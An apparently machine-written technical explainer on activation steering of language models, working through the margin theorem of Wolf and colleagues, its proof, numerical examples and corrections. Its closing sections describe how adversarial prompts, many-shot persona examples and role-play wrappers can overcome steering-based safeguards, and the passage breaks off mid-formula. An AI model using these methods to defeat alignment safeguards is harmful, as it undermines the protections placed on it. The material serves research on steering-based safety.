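# Linear separability of aligned and misaligned answers as a condition for steering language models

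## How a language model chooses its next word and what steering changes

Steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model runs, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally, which changes the text it produces. A model that used to comply with dangerous requests may start refusing them, or the reverse. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the theory of steering lags well behind the practice. In one of the few theorems on the subject, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that steering makes aligned answers more probable if the change it causes in the model's last layer linearly separates aligned from misaligned answers with a margin.

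### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that repeating this step produces long answers.

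The model first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of a layer. An attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block processes the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector. The hidden state at a given layer is this running total, which represents the text so far.

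The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell what a hidden state represents by looking at it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls these vectors "lists of raw numbers". The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position in the text. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole text.

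After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix, U, to turn one hidden state into a score for every token. U has one row per token, and each row is as long as the hidden state. The model multiplies a token's row by the hidden state entry by entry and adds up the products. The result (the inner product) is that token's score, or logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the same rule but transposes the matrix, so each token has a column instead of a row. If a token is a possible answer to a query, its row is called the answer vector. The logit is high when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as the answer vector, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

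Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / (sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j)

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

In a simplified example, a hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the vocabulary has four tokens. Someone has asked the model for help with something harmful. The tokens "Sorry" and "Cannot" begin a refusal, while "Sure" and "Here" begin a compliant answer. The last hidden state is (1, 1).

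| Token | Answer vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | (2, −1) | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |
| Cannot | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Sure | (−1, 3) | 2 | 7.39 | 53% |
| Here | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |

This model will probably comply. Under the softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, which matters a good deal for the theorem. The logit for "Sure" is 1 higher than the logit for "Sorry", so "Sure" is e (about 2.7) times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are. Raising all four logits by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged. To make refusal more likely, an intervention has to raise the logits of the refusing tokens relative to those of the complying tokens.

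### Adding a vector

Since the layers already work by adding to the hidden state, steering amounts to one more addition. At a chosen layer,

hidden state ← hidden state + r_e × steering vector

where r_e, the steering coefficient, sets how hard to push. A negative coefficient pushes the opposite way. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues write α for the same number.) Wolf and colleagues allow a different vector at every layer, scale each one to length 1 and multiply them all by the same r_e; a layer they leave alone gets a vector of zeros.

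Researchers differ on where they add the vector. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tests every layer, steering one at a time, whereas Wolf and colleagues steered a range of layers at once. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues added their vector at every position after the user's prompt. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds little computation at run time. However, too large a coefficient degrades the model's other abilities.

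Adding a vector at layer 10 changes the input to every later layer through layer 32, and each layer transforms that change in a way that depends on the text. The steering shift, δr, is the resulting change in the last hidden state for a given query. The unembedding matrix converts this shift, rather than the steering vector itself, into a change in the logits.

Suppose steering shifts the last hidden state in the small example by (1, 0), from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The logits of "Sorry", "Cannot", "Sure" and "Here" become 3, 1, 1 and 0, and their probabilities become 76%, 10%, 10% and 4%, so the model will now probably refuse.

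### Where the vector comes from

The remaining problem is to find a vector that stands for "refusal" among lists of thousands of numbers. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the work into reading a concept from the model's internal representations and then using it to control the output. The reading step usually starts with text that shows the behaviour and text that shows its opposite. The engineer runs both through the model, records the hidden states and looks for differences between the two sets.

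The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to subtract the average hidden state on negative examples from the average on positive examples. This is called the difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question, one ending in the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the other in the letter that doesn't. They subtracted the hidden states within each pair, at the position of the letter, and averaged the differences over all pairs. Because the prompts in a pair are otherwise identical, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour should cancel. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies the same method to refusal, subtracting the hidden states for non-refusing examples from those for refusing examples to get one vector per layer.

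Wolf and colleagues cite *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) for this method, but Jorgensen and colleagues subtract the average over a sample of general training text, rather than over examples of the opposite behaviour. Their version suits targets that have no obvious opposite, such as the genre of a story.

The other common method also begins with the paired differences but takes their first principal component, the unit vector v whose squared inner product with the differences is highest on average. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, found that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough, and Wolf and colleagues used Zou's code with 128 pairs in their experiments. Because squaring discards the sign, v and −v do equally well, and labelled examples are needed to determine which one points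 towards the behaviour.

The two methods can give different directions. If two pairs have differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) because the second numbers cancel. The first principal component is (0, 1) because the second numbers are larger in magnitude, even though the positive example is higher in that direction in one pair and lower in the other. The methods usually differ less on real data. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work on sentiment in which the two gave similar vectors.

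*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. Adding the vector for "Love" minus "Hate" made a model continue the words "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Zou and colleagues followed with representation engineering later that year. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list more recent applications, including refusal, reducing hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) counts steering vectors among the standard trained tools for detection and control.

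### Separable sets and margins

Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them without error. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line. In a plot of the four answer vectors from the table, the two refusing tokens are at the lower right and the two complying tokens are at the upper left, so a vertical line through zero separates them. With three numbers per point the boundary is a plane, and with 4,096 it is a hyperplane, which works the same way. Some sets can't be separated like this, for example when one forms a ring around the other.

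Panickssery and colleagues made plots of this kind for a real model, Llama 2 7B Chat, by projecting its hidden states on a set of refusal questions down to two dimensions. The points visibly grouped by behaviour at layer 10 but not at layer 9. They could always be split by whether the prompt ended in "A" or "B", so a clean boundary in a plot may have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. The plots also show hidden states, whereas the theorem concerns answer vectors.

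The margin measures how much room there is between the sets. Choose a direction, note how far along it each point lies, and find the smallest gap between any point of one set and any point of the other. In the example, take the horizontal direction. The refusing tokens lie at 2 and 1 and the complying tokens both lie at −1, so the margin is 2. (Textbooks often count half of this, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. Wolf and colleagues' margin, Δ, is the whole gap.)

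The two sets are separable, but not along every direction. Along the diagonal that runs up and to the right, "Sure" comes first, "Sorry" and "Here" tie for second, and "Cannot" comes last, so this direction doesn't separate them. The theorem is specifically about the direction of the steering shift. That matters because separability alone is a weak property when vectors have many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, some hyperplane will divide almost any 4,097 points into any two groups.

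### Scoring the behaviour

To express alignment as a number, Wolf and colleagues choose one behaviour and score every possible answer +1 if it is aligned with that behaviour and −1 if it is misaligned. For harmful requests, a refusal scores +1 and a compliant answer −1. In their experiments on racism, they showed the model a racist statement and scored its answer by whether it agreed or disagreed.

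The behaviour expectation, B, is the average score over the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. With scores of +1 and −1 this comes to

B = probability of an aligned answer − probability of a misaligned answer

B is +1 for a model certain to refuse, −1 for one certain to comply, and 0 for one equally likely to do either. Every answer is either aligned or misaligned, so the probability of an aligned answer is (1 + B) / 2.

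Before steering, the model in the example refuses with probability 0.27 and complies with probability 0.73, so B is −0.46. After the shift of (1, 0), B is 0.72. In this example, a single token decides whether the answer counts as a refusal. The main theorem makes the same simplification, and an appendix extends the theorem to longer answers. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues had the models write full responses to 100 harmful instructions and checked which instructions the models refused.

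B measures only the chosen behaviour. A model that replied "Sorry" to every question, harmful or not, would score a perfect +1 on harmful requests. Wolf and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, helpfulness, as the probability that the model answers an ordinary question correctly.

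## What exactly has to be separated

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues rests mainly on an assumption about the direction of the steering shift, δr. For a given query, take any aligned token i and any misaligned token j. Then

⟨δr / |δr|, Uᵀe_i − Uᵀe_j⟩ > Δ

Here e_i is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of token i, so Uᵀe_i is just the answer vector of token i. |δr| is the length of the shift, and dividing δr by it leaves a vector of length 1 that points the same way. The angle brackets stand for the inner product. The left-hand side is therefore how far the aligned answer vector lies ahead of the misaligned one along the direction of the shift. That lead has to exceed the margin, Δ, for every pair. (In the formula the smallest lead is larger than Δ, while in Wolf and colleagues' prose it is equal to Δ. Nothing depends on this, and the examples below use the smallest lead itself.)

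The condition is easier to grasp in terms of logits. Steering moves the last hidden state by δr, so the logit of token i changes by the inner product of δr with its answer vector. Multiplying both sides of the formula by |δr| gives

(change in logit i) − (change in logit j) > Δ|δr|

Steering must raise the logit of every aligned answer by at least Δ|δr| relative to every misaligned one. The aligned logits may fall, as long as the misaligned ones fall by at least Δ|δr| more. Because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, steering multiplies the odds of any aligned token against any misaligned one by at least exp(Δ|δr|).

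*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule in a different way. In its derivation, adding m times a concept's vector to a hidden state adds a·m to the log odds of the concept, where a is a constant. This assumes that the weights that turn a hidden state into the concept's probability point along the concept's vector. Wolf and colleagues make a similar assumption, that steering pushes in a direction the output responds to.

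### A four-token example

This example again has a harmful request and four possible first tokens, but "I" (as in "I can't help with that") replaces "Cannot" and the probabilities are different.

| Token | Type | Probability before steering | Logit change per unit of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | aligned | 0.15 | +0.8 |
| I | aligned | 0.10 | +0.5 |
| Sure | misaligned | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| Here | misaligned | 0.25 | −0.4 |

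The last column gives each answer vector's position along the direction of the shift. "Sorry" is ahead of "Sure" by 1.0 and "Here" by 1.2, and "I" is ahead of them by 0.7 and 0.9, respectively. The smallest gap is 0.7, so the condition holds with Δ = 0.7. The behaviour expectation, B, starts at 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

The pair "I" and "Sure" sets the margin because steering changes its probability ratio more slowly than any other pair's. Before steering, "I" is a fifth as probable as "Sure". A shift of length 1 multiplies that ratio by e^0.7, or about 2, and a shift of length 2 multiplies it by about 4.

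Now suppose the request is worded differently, and the same steering changes the logit of "Here" by +0.6 instead of −0.4. "Here" then gains 0.1 more than "I", so the condition fails, even though the aligned tokens still gain more on average (0.65 against 0.2). A shift of length 1 would still raise B from −0.5 to about −0.27. The condition is therefore sufficient for steering to help, but not necessary. A single badly placed token can break it, even one the model would almost never produce, which is why Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates some misclassified answers.

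### How long the shift is

An engineer sets the steering coefficient, r_e, and has no direct control over δr. Wolf and colleagues connect the two with a further assumption (their Assumption 1; the condition on direction is Assumption 2). For small coefficients,

|δr| = λ|r_e|

where λ is a positive constant. Doubling the coefficient doubles the length of the shift, and a coefficient of 1/λ produces the shift of length 1 used in the table. Their reason is the usual one for smooth functions: a small enough change in the input to the later layers produces a roughly proportional change in the output. They add that the argument only needs |δr| to grow whenever |r_e| does, and that they chose proportionality because it is simple and fits their measurements. The statement of the theorem describes λ as dependent on the model, but the assumption itself lets it vary with the query as well.

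Assumption 1 covers only the length of the shift. The direction could in principle change as the coefficient grows, so a shift that separates the answers at one strength might not separate them at another. This shouldn't happen for small coefficients, because the whole shift vector, not just its length, is then proportional to the coefficient. But a negative coefficient reverses the shift and puts every misaligned answer ahead of every aligned one.

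Many real models, including the Llama family, rescale the last hidden state to a roughly standard size just before applying the unembedding matrix. Wolf and colleagues' formula for the logits omits this step, which Billa (2026) includes in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. The arithmetic above is exact only if δr is the change in the rescaled state. Because that state has a roughly fixed size, it can change only by a limited amount, so |δr| can't grow in proportion to r_e indefinitely.

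### One query at a time

The shift and the division of tokens into aligned and misaligned both depend on the query. Only the answer vectors stay fixed, because they are rows of a matrix that steering does not change. The condition can therefore hold for one query and fail for another, even with the same model and steering vector.

Suppose "A" is the aligned answer to a multiple-choice question about power-seeking and "B" is the aligned answer to one about flattery. A shift that raises "A" relative to "B" improves the first answer but worsens the second, so no single shift can improve both. A single steering vector can improve both only if the later layers turn it into different shifts for different questions.

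In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) studied this kind of variation on 13 sets of 1,000 such questions. For each question they steered with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the log-probability of the aligned answer minus that of the misaligned one, and fitted a line, whose slope is the question's steerability. With one aligned and one misaligned answer, the difference in log-probabilities equals the difference in logits, so the slope is Δλ as long as Assumption 1 holds. The condition therefore holds for a question when its slope is positive, and steering backfires when the slope is negative.

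Gadgil and colleagues then looked for the layer at which steering gave each question the highest slope. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, this layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the layer that worked best for the whole set. In Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, which has 40 layers, the average distance was 6.5 layers. Using the best layer for each question raised steerability by an average of 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. Some gain was inevitable, since the common layer is always among the options, but gains this large suggest that the margin varies widely from question to question. They also built a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens, in which two inputs need steering at layer 1 and the other two need it at layer 2.

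*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measures the shift directly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, comparing the average shifts in the last layer that result from steering at different layers. Most of them point in similar directions, but steering at the last layer itself produces a quite different shift. However, an average shift could separate the answers well even if the shifts for many individual queries did not.

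### Three claims that sound alike

"Aligned and misaligned answers are linearly separable" could mean any of the following:

- At some layer inside the model, a hyperplane divides the hidden states for aligned texts from those for misaligned texts.
- Some direction separates the answer vectors of the aligned tokens from those of the misaligned tokens.
- The steering shift for this query separates those answer vectors.

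The theorem needs the steering shift itself to do the separating. (In its wording, the answers are linearly separable *and* the shift classifies them with margin Δ. The shift couldn't classify them if they weren't separable, so the first half adds nothing.)

Most of the evidence cited for separability concerns hidden states. A recent example is *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), in which a model answered each user prompt under two system prompts, one aligned and one malicious. Averaging the hidden states over each response gave one point per response, and a linear classifier trained on these points supplied the steering vector. For both traits tested, the aligned and malicious responses formed well-separated clusters. The hidden states of individual tokens were also separated clearly enough that a fixed threshold could be used to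 decide whether to steer at each token.

That is useful for building a steering method, but the points are hidden states, whereas the theorem concerns answer vectors, which exist before the model processes any text. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that steering vectors come from representations of texts rather than from answer vectors, and say they expect the steering vectors to behave similarly on both.

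Hidden states can be linearly separable along a direction that has no effect on the model's answer probabilities. Suppose the seventh number in the last hidden state is high after harmful requests and low after harmless ones, and every answer vector has the same seventh entry. That number alone perfectly separates the hidden states, but changing it shifts every logit by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change.

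Billa found something like this in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using simple completions such as sums and capital cities. A trained linear probe (a classifier that reads a property off hidden states) was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect on the probability of the target token. Billa concludes that steering depends on whether the concept lines up with the model's own output projection, and that a concept can be linearly separable without lining up this way. In another test, Billa took the direction that separated the hidden states for odd and even numbers and applied the unembedding matrix to it to see which tokens it favoured. The token "odd" ranked 13,440th, and steering along that direction raised the token's probability by only 0.003.

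### Why some direction nearly always works

A counting result from the 1960s explains why separability alone is such a weak property in many dimensions.

Take p points in d dimensions and label each one aligned or misaligned. There are 2^p ways to do this. How many of them can a hyperplane reproduce? If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the answer doesn't depend on where they are:

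separable labellings = 2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The result usually carries the name of Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, although Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits numerous earlier proofs.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version of the argument. It starts with the separable labellings of p points and adds one more point. If a hyperplane that produces a given labelling can pass through the new point, then shifting the hyperplane slightly can put the point in either group, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays as one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a particular point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is the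 number of separable labellings of p points in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step, starting from a single point, gives the formula.

In a plane, three points that aren't in a line have 8 labellings, all of them separable. Four points have 16 labellings, 14 of them separable. When the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that put diagonally opposite corners together. Whenever p is no more than d + 1, the sum in the brackets runs over every possible choice and equals 2^(p−1), so all 2^p labellings are separable.

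Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat, whose hidden states have 5,120 numbers according to *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024). With that many dimensions, any labelling of up to 5,121 answer vectors in general position is separable. Wolf and colleagues tested their assumption on 80 tokens, 40 good and 40 bad, and some direction would almost certainly separate those tokens even if the labels had been assigned at random. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) points out that, with this many dimensions, for any order of the points there is also a direction that ranks them in that order.

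Separating 80 tokens also gives no information about the next one. Cover showed that when there are no more points than dimensions, some hyperplane that divides the old points correctly puts a new point in general position in one group, and another puts it in the other. The same applies to hidden states. Wolf and colleagues computed each steering vector from 128 pairs of texts, and 256 points in 5,120 dimensions are separable however one labels them. A classifier trained on so few texts therefore has to be tested on texts it wasn't trained on.

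The guarantee doesn't hold for long lists. With 5,120 dimensions, the share of labellings that are separable falls to exactly half at 10,242 points and then drops quickly. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and only 2,304 dimensions, so practically no random labelling of the whole vocabulary is separable. Real labels aren't random, and refusing tokens may well cluster together. Still, Assumption 2, which strictly covers every token with a score, is a much stronger claim about a whole vocabulary than about the 80 tokens that matter most for a particular query.

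Even with only 80 tokens, a separating direction is hard to find by chance. If the answer vectors were scattered at random, a direction chosen without regard to them would put all 40 aligned tokens ahead of all 40 misaligned ones about once in 10^23 attempts. Clustering would improve those odds, perhaps enormously. Still, a steering shift that separates the tokens would be informative about the shift, whereas the existence of some separating direction follows almost entirely from the number of dimensions.

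The size of the margin also depends on the direction. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the answer vectors were (2, −1) and (1, −1) for the refusing tokens and (−1, 3) and (−1, 2) for the complying ones. A shift along (2, −3) separates them with a margin of 3.6, against 2 for the horizontal shift. This is the largest possible margin, because it equals the distance between the closest refusing and complying vectors, and no direction can give a margin greater than that distance. A shift along (3, 1) also separates the tokens, but with a margin of about 0.6. Since the condition guarantees a relative change in logits of Δ|δr|, a shift along (3, 1) has to be nearly six times as long as one along (2, −3) to guarantee the same effect.

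## How a margin raises the probability of aligned answers

The margin condition compares aligned and misaligned tokens one pair at a time. Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues turns these comparisons into a lower bound on the behaviour expectation, B. The proof is easiest to follow in terms of the odds of an aligned answer, P₊/P₋, where P₊ is the total probability of the aligned tokens and P₋ is that of the misaligned tokens.

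### The proof

If the shift, δr, changes the logit of token i by c_i, it multiplies the token's weight in the softmax (the exponential of its logit) by exp(c_i). The total of the weights cancels out of the odds:

new odds = (sum of p_i exp(c_i) over aligned tokens) / (sum of p_j exp(c_j) over misaligned tokens)

Here p_i is the probability of token i before steering.

Now assume the worst. Suppose every aligned token gained only as much as the aligned token that gains least, and every misaligned token gained as much as the misaligned token that gains most. This can only lower the odds, and it lets both exponentials come out of the sums:

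new odds ≥ (P₊ / P₋) × exp(smallest aligned c − largest misaligned c)

The difference in the exponent is the smallest lead of any aligned token over any misaligned one. Under the margin condition it is at least Δ|δr|, so

new odds ≥ old odds × exp(Δ|δr|)

All that remains is to convert odds into B. Since P₊ and P₋ add up to 1, B equals (odds − 1) / (odds + 1), which is the same as tanh(½ log odds). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to +1 and passes through zero at zero, and arctanh is its inverse. So arctanh B is half the log odds, and adding Δ|δr| to the log odds adds only half as much to arctanh B. Replacing |δr| by λr_e, for a positive coefficient, gives

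B ≥ tanh(Δλr_e / 2 + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the behaviour expectation before steering.

Wolf and colleagues state the theorem without the factor of ½ in the main text of their paper, but the proof in their appendix ends with it and is correct. If a model has one aligned and one misaligned token, equally probable, and a shift raises the aligned logit by 2 relative to the misaligned one, the odds of the aligned token rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, and B rises from 0 to 0.76. The formula in the main text would give a B of at least 0.96.

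The four-token example from the previous section, with its margin of 0.7, shows the same thing.

| Length of shift | Lower bound with the ½ | Exact B | Formula without the ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A shift of length 2 multiplies the weights of "Sorry", "I", "Sure" and "Here" (initially 0.15, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.25) by e^1.6, e^1.0, e^−0.4 and e^−0.8. The aligned weights then sum to 1.015 and the misaligned ones to 0.447, so B is 0.39. The bound is only 0.15 because it is computed as if "Sorry", the more probable refusal, gained no more than "I", and "Here" lost no more than "Sure". The formula without the ½ gives a value above the true one in every row but the first, so it is not a lower bound.

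### The shape of the curve

The guaranteed gain in log odds is linear, at Δλ per unit of the coefficient. The corresponding bound on B is an S-curve, steepest where B is zero and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope at r_e = 0 is Δλ(1 − B₀²)/2, which is 0.375Δλ if B₀ is −0.5 but only about 0.01Δλ if B₀ is −0.99. Wolf and colleagues are describing the middle of this curve when they write that alignment increases linearly with steering, and they note that a model with B₀ very close to −1 needs a larger coefficient to reach the linear part.

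Taimeskhanov and colleagues also arrived at a tanh curve, from different assumptions. They analysed a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which each concept is a set of tokens. In this model, steering with a difference of means raises the total probability of the target concept along a tanh curve, after some stretching of the horizontal axis.

The probability of a single token can rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this happens to most tokens in their model, including most tokens of the target concept. In the four-token example, the probability of "I" rises from 10% to about 19% at a shift of 2.4, then falls to 16% at a shift of 4 as "Sorry" becomes more probable. A token gains probability only while its logit rises faster than the average rate across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That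 average rate keeps increasing because the tokens with the fastest-rising logits gain probability. Theorem 1 applies to the aligned tokens as a group, so it would still hold if steering reduced every refusal to one stock phrase.

### Separated averages are enough for a small shift

The worst-case step makes the proof short, but it demands more than a small improvement needs. Let g_i be the change in the logit of token i per unit of shift, so that the g_i are the +0.8, +0.5, −0.2 and −0.4 of the example. As the shift grows, the softmax changes each probability p_i at the rate p_i(g_i − ḡ), where ḡ is the average of g over all tokens, weighted by probability. Adding this up over the aligned tokens gives

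rate of change of P₊ = P₊(1 − P₊)(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of g over the aligned tokens and over the misaligned ones, again weighted by probability. A small shift therefore makes aligned answers more probable whenever μ₊ is greater than μ₋. The groups can overlap as much as they like.

In the example, μ₊ is 0.68 and μ₋ is −0.27, so P₊ initially rises by about 0.18 per unit of shift (0.25 × 0.75 × 0.95). The margin condition failed for the reworded request, where steering raised the logit of "Here" by 0.6. But μ₋ for that request is 0.07, which is far below μ₊, so P₊ still rises, by about 0.12 per unit.

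Without a margin, B can rise under a small shift and fall under a larger one, because the averages depend on the current probabilities, which change as the shift grows. Suppose a third wording makes the logit of "Here" rise by 1.0 per unit. At the start μ₋ is only 0.2, because "Sure" is twice as probable as "Here" and its logit falls, so B rises. But the logit of "Here" rises faster than any other token's, so μ₋ increases with the shift. B climbs from −0.5 to about −0.35 at a shift of 1.5, then falls to −0.52 by a shift of 4, slightly worse than with no steering. An engineer who tested only small coefficients would conclude that steering works for this request.

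The log odds of an aligned answer change at the rate μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the average gains of aligned and misaligned tokens. With a margin of Δ, every aligned token gains at least Δ more than every misaligned one, so this difference is at least Δ however the probabilities change. Over a shift of length |δr|, the log odds therefore rise by at least Δ|δr|, which gives a second proof of Theorem 1.

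Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, label each token 1 if it expresses a concept and 0 otherwise, and use the model's derivatives to calculate how a small step at an intermediate layer changes each logit. To first order, the concept's probability changes by the covariance between the labels and the logit changes, with each token in the vocabulary weighted by its probability. For a group of tokens with total probability P₊, this covariance is exactly P₊(1 − P₊)(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the probability-weighted mean logit changes inside and outside the group.

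A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, and Shafran and Geva give each of the three a name:

- Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes. It is low if the step moves all the probable tokens' logits by nearly the same amount, or hardly moves them.
- Responsiveness is the standard deviation of the labels, which equals the square root of P₊(1 − P₊). It is low when the concept is nearly certain or nearly impossible.
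- Alignment is the correlation between the labels and the logit changes. It is negative if the step favours the wrong tokens.

In the four-token example, these are 0.42, 0.43 and 0.97, and their product is the 0.18 found above. Responsiveness is why the tanh curve is flat at both ends. If the model refuses with probability 0.005 instead of 0.25, the same logit changes raise that probability about 38 times more slowly.

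This account also does not need Assumption 1, since the derivatives connect the step at the intermediate layer directly to the logits. However, it addresses only whether a small step helps and gives no definite result for large ones, whereas Theorem 1 addresses whether a step of any size must help.

### "For any adversarial attack"

Because the bound tends to 1 as the coefficient grows, Wolf and colleagues conclude that steering can in principle produce an aligned response "for any adversarial attack". Their Corollary 1 makes this precise. Given a prompt that makes the model misbehave, and any small ε, a large enough coefficient brings B above 1 − ε. Solving the bound for r_e gives the size required:

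r_e > [log((2 − ε)/ε) + log((1 − B₀)/(1 + B₀))] / (Δλ)

With ε = 0.1, B₀ = −0.5 and Δλ = 0.5, the coefficient has to exceed about 8.1.

The coefficient in the published corollary is too small for two reasons. The missing ½ carries over into its formula, which halves the coefficient. The formula also uses γ, a negative number that B₀ is assumed to lie below, in place of B₀ itself, even though B₀ is lower. For example, the corollary allows γ = −0.1 for a prompt with B₀ = −0.9. With ε = 0.1 and Δλ = 0.5, the published formula then gives a coefficient of 3.1, but the correct value is 11.8. At 3.1, the proof guarantees only that B is above −0.60. Both errors are easy to fix, and the corrected corollary is true.

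Under the corollary, every prompt that satisfies the conditions has a coefficient that works, but that coefficient depends on the prompt through B₀, Δ and λ. The corollary does not establish that a single coefficient works for every prompt, which a company releasing a steered model would want to know. The company has to choose the coefficient r_e first, and an attacker can then look for a prompt with a lower B₀ or a smaller margin. A single coefficient would be enough only if, across all possible prompts, Δλ never fell below some positive number and B₀ never came arbitrarily close to −1.

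There is evidence that B₀ can keep falling. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* combines steering with prompts that contain up to 128 worked examples of a model answering yes-or-no questions in an undesirable persona, such as a psychopathic one. In the formula fitted there, the log odds of the persona's answer are

a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering coefficient, N is the number of examples and the other letters are constants fitted to the data (this γ has nothing to do with the one in Corollary 1). Steering and examples simply add up. For every steering strength there is therefore a number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more probable one, and across the five personas tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

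Steering away from the persona with a fixed coefficient therefore delays the crossover for a defender, but a long enough prompt will still produce it, even if the margin never changes. The delay can be long, because each further example has less effect than the one before. If the exponent 1 − α were ½, steering that doubled the log odds to be overcome would quadruple the number of examples needed. By Corollary 1, a larger coefficient would restore the aligned answer, but only within the range where the formula works. The response to steering followed the predicted curve only for coefficients between −3 and 3 for some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others.

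The last layer also limits how far steering can raise B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when a transformer rescales its last hidden state, the logits approach fixed values as the coefficient grows, and that these values depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt. B then levels off at the value those logits determine, which may be well below 1 − ε.

An attack may also remove the margin, because the query in Theorem 1 includes anything the attacker has added, so the shift can change too. A margin measured on plain harmful requests is no evidence of a margin on the same requests wrapped in a role-play or followed by a string of odd symbols. Wolf and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the vectors add up to a good classifier of the answers in the last layer, so the guarantee covers any attack that leaves the margin intact. The experiments they cite suggest that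 steering withstands many attacks but not all. In work by Zou and colleagues, steering cut the success rate of adversarial attacks from 50% to less than 15%.

### The contrast with prompting

Wolf and colleagues present the corollary as an advantage of steering over prompting. They compare it with a theorem that some of them had proved a year earlier in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). That paper treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved. The ill-behaved source has weight α, which may be tiny. The two sources must also be distinguishable, meaning that on text from the ill-behaved source, each further sentence raises the log odds of that source over the other by more than β on average.

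An attacker can exploit this by writing a prompt in the style of the ill-behaved source. Each sentence is evidence that the rest of the text will come from there too, and the model's predictions move accordingly. After n sentences the odds of the ill-behaved source have grown from about α to about α·exp(βn). The theorem states that a prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

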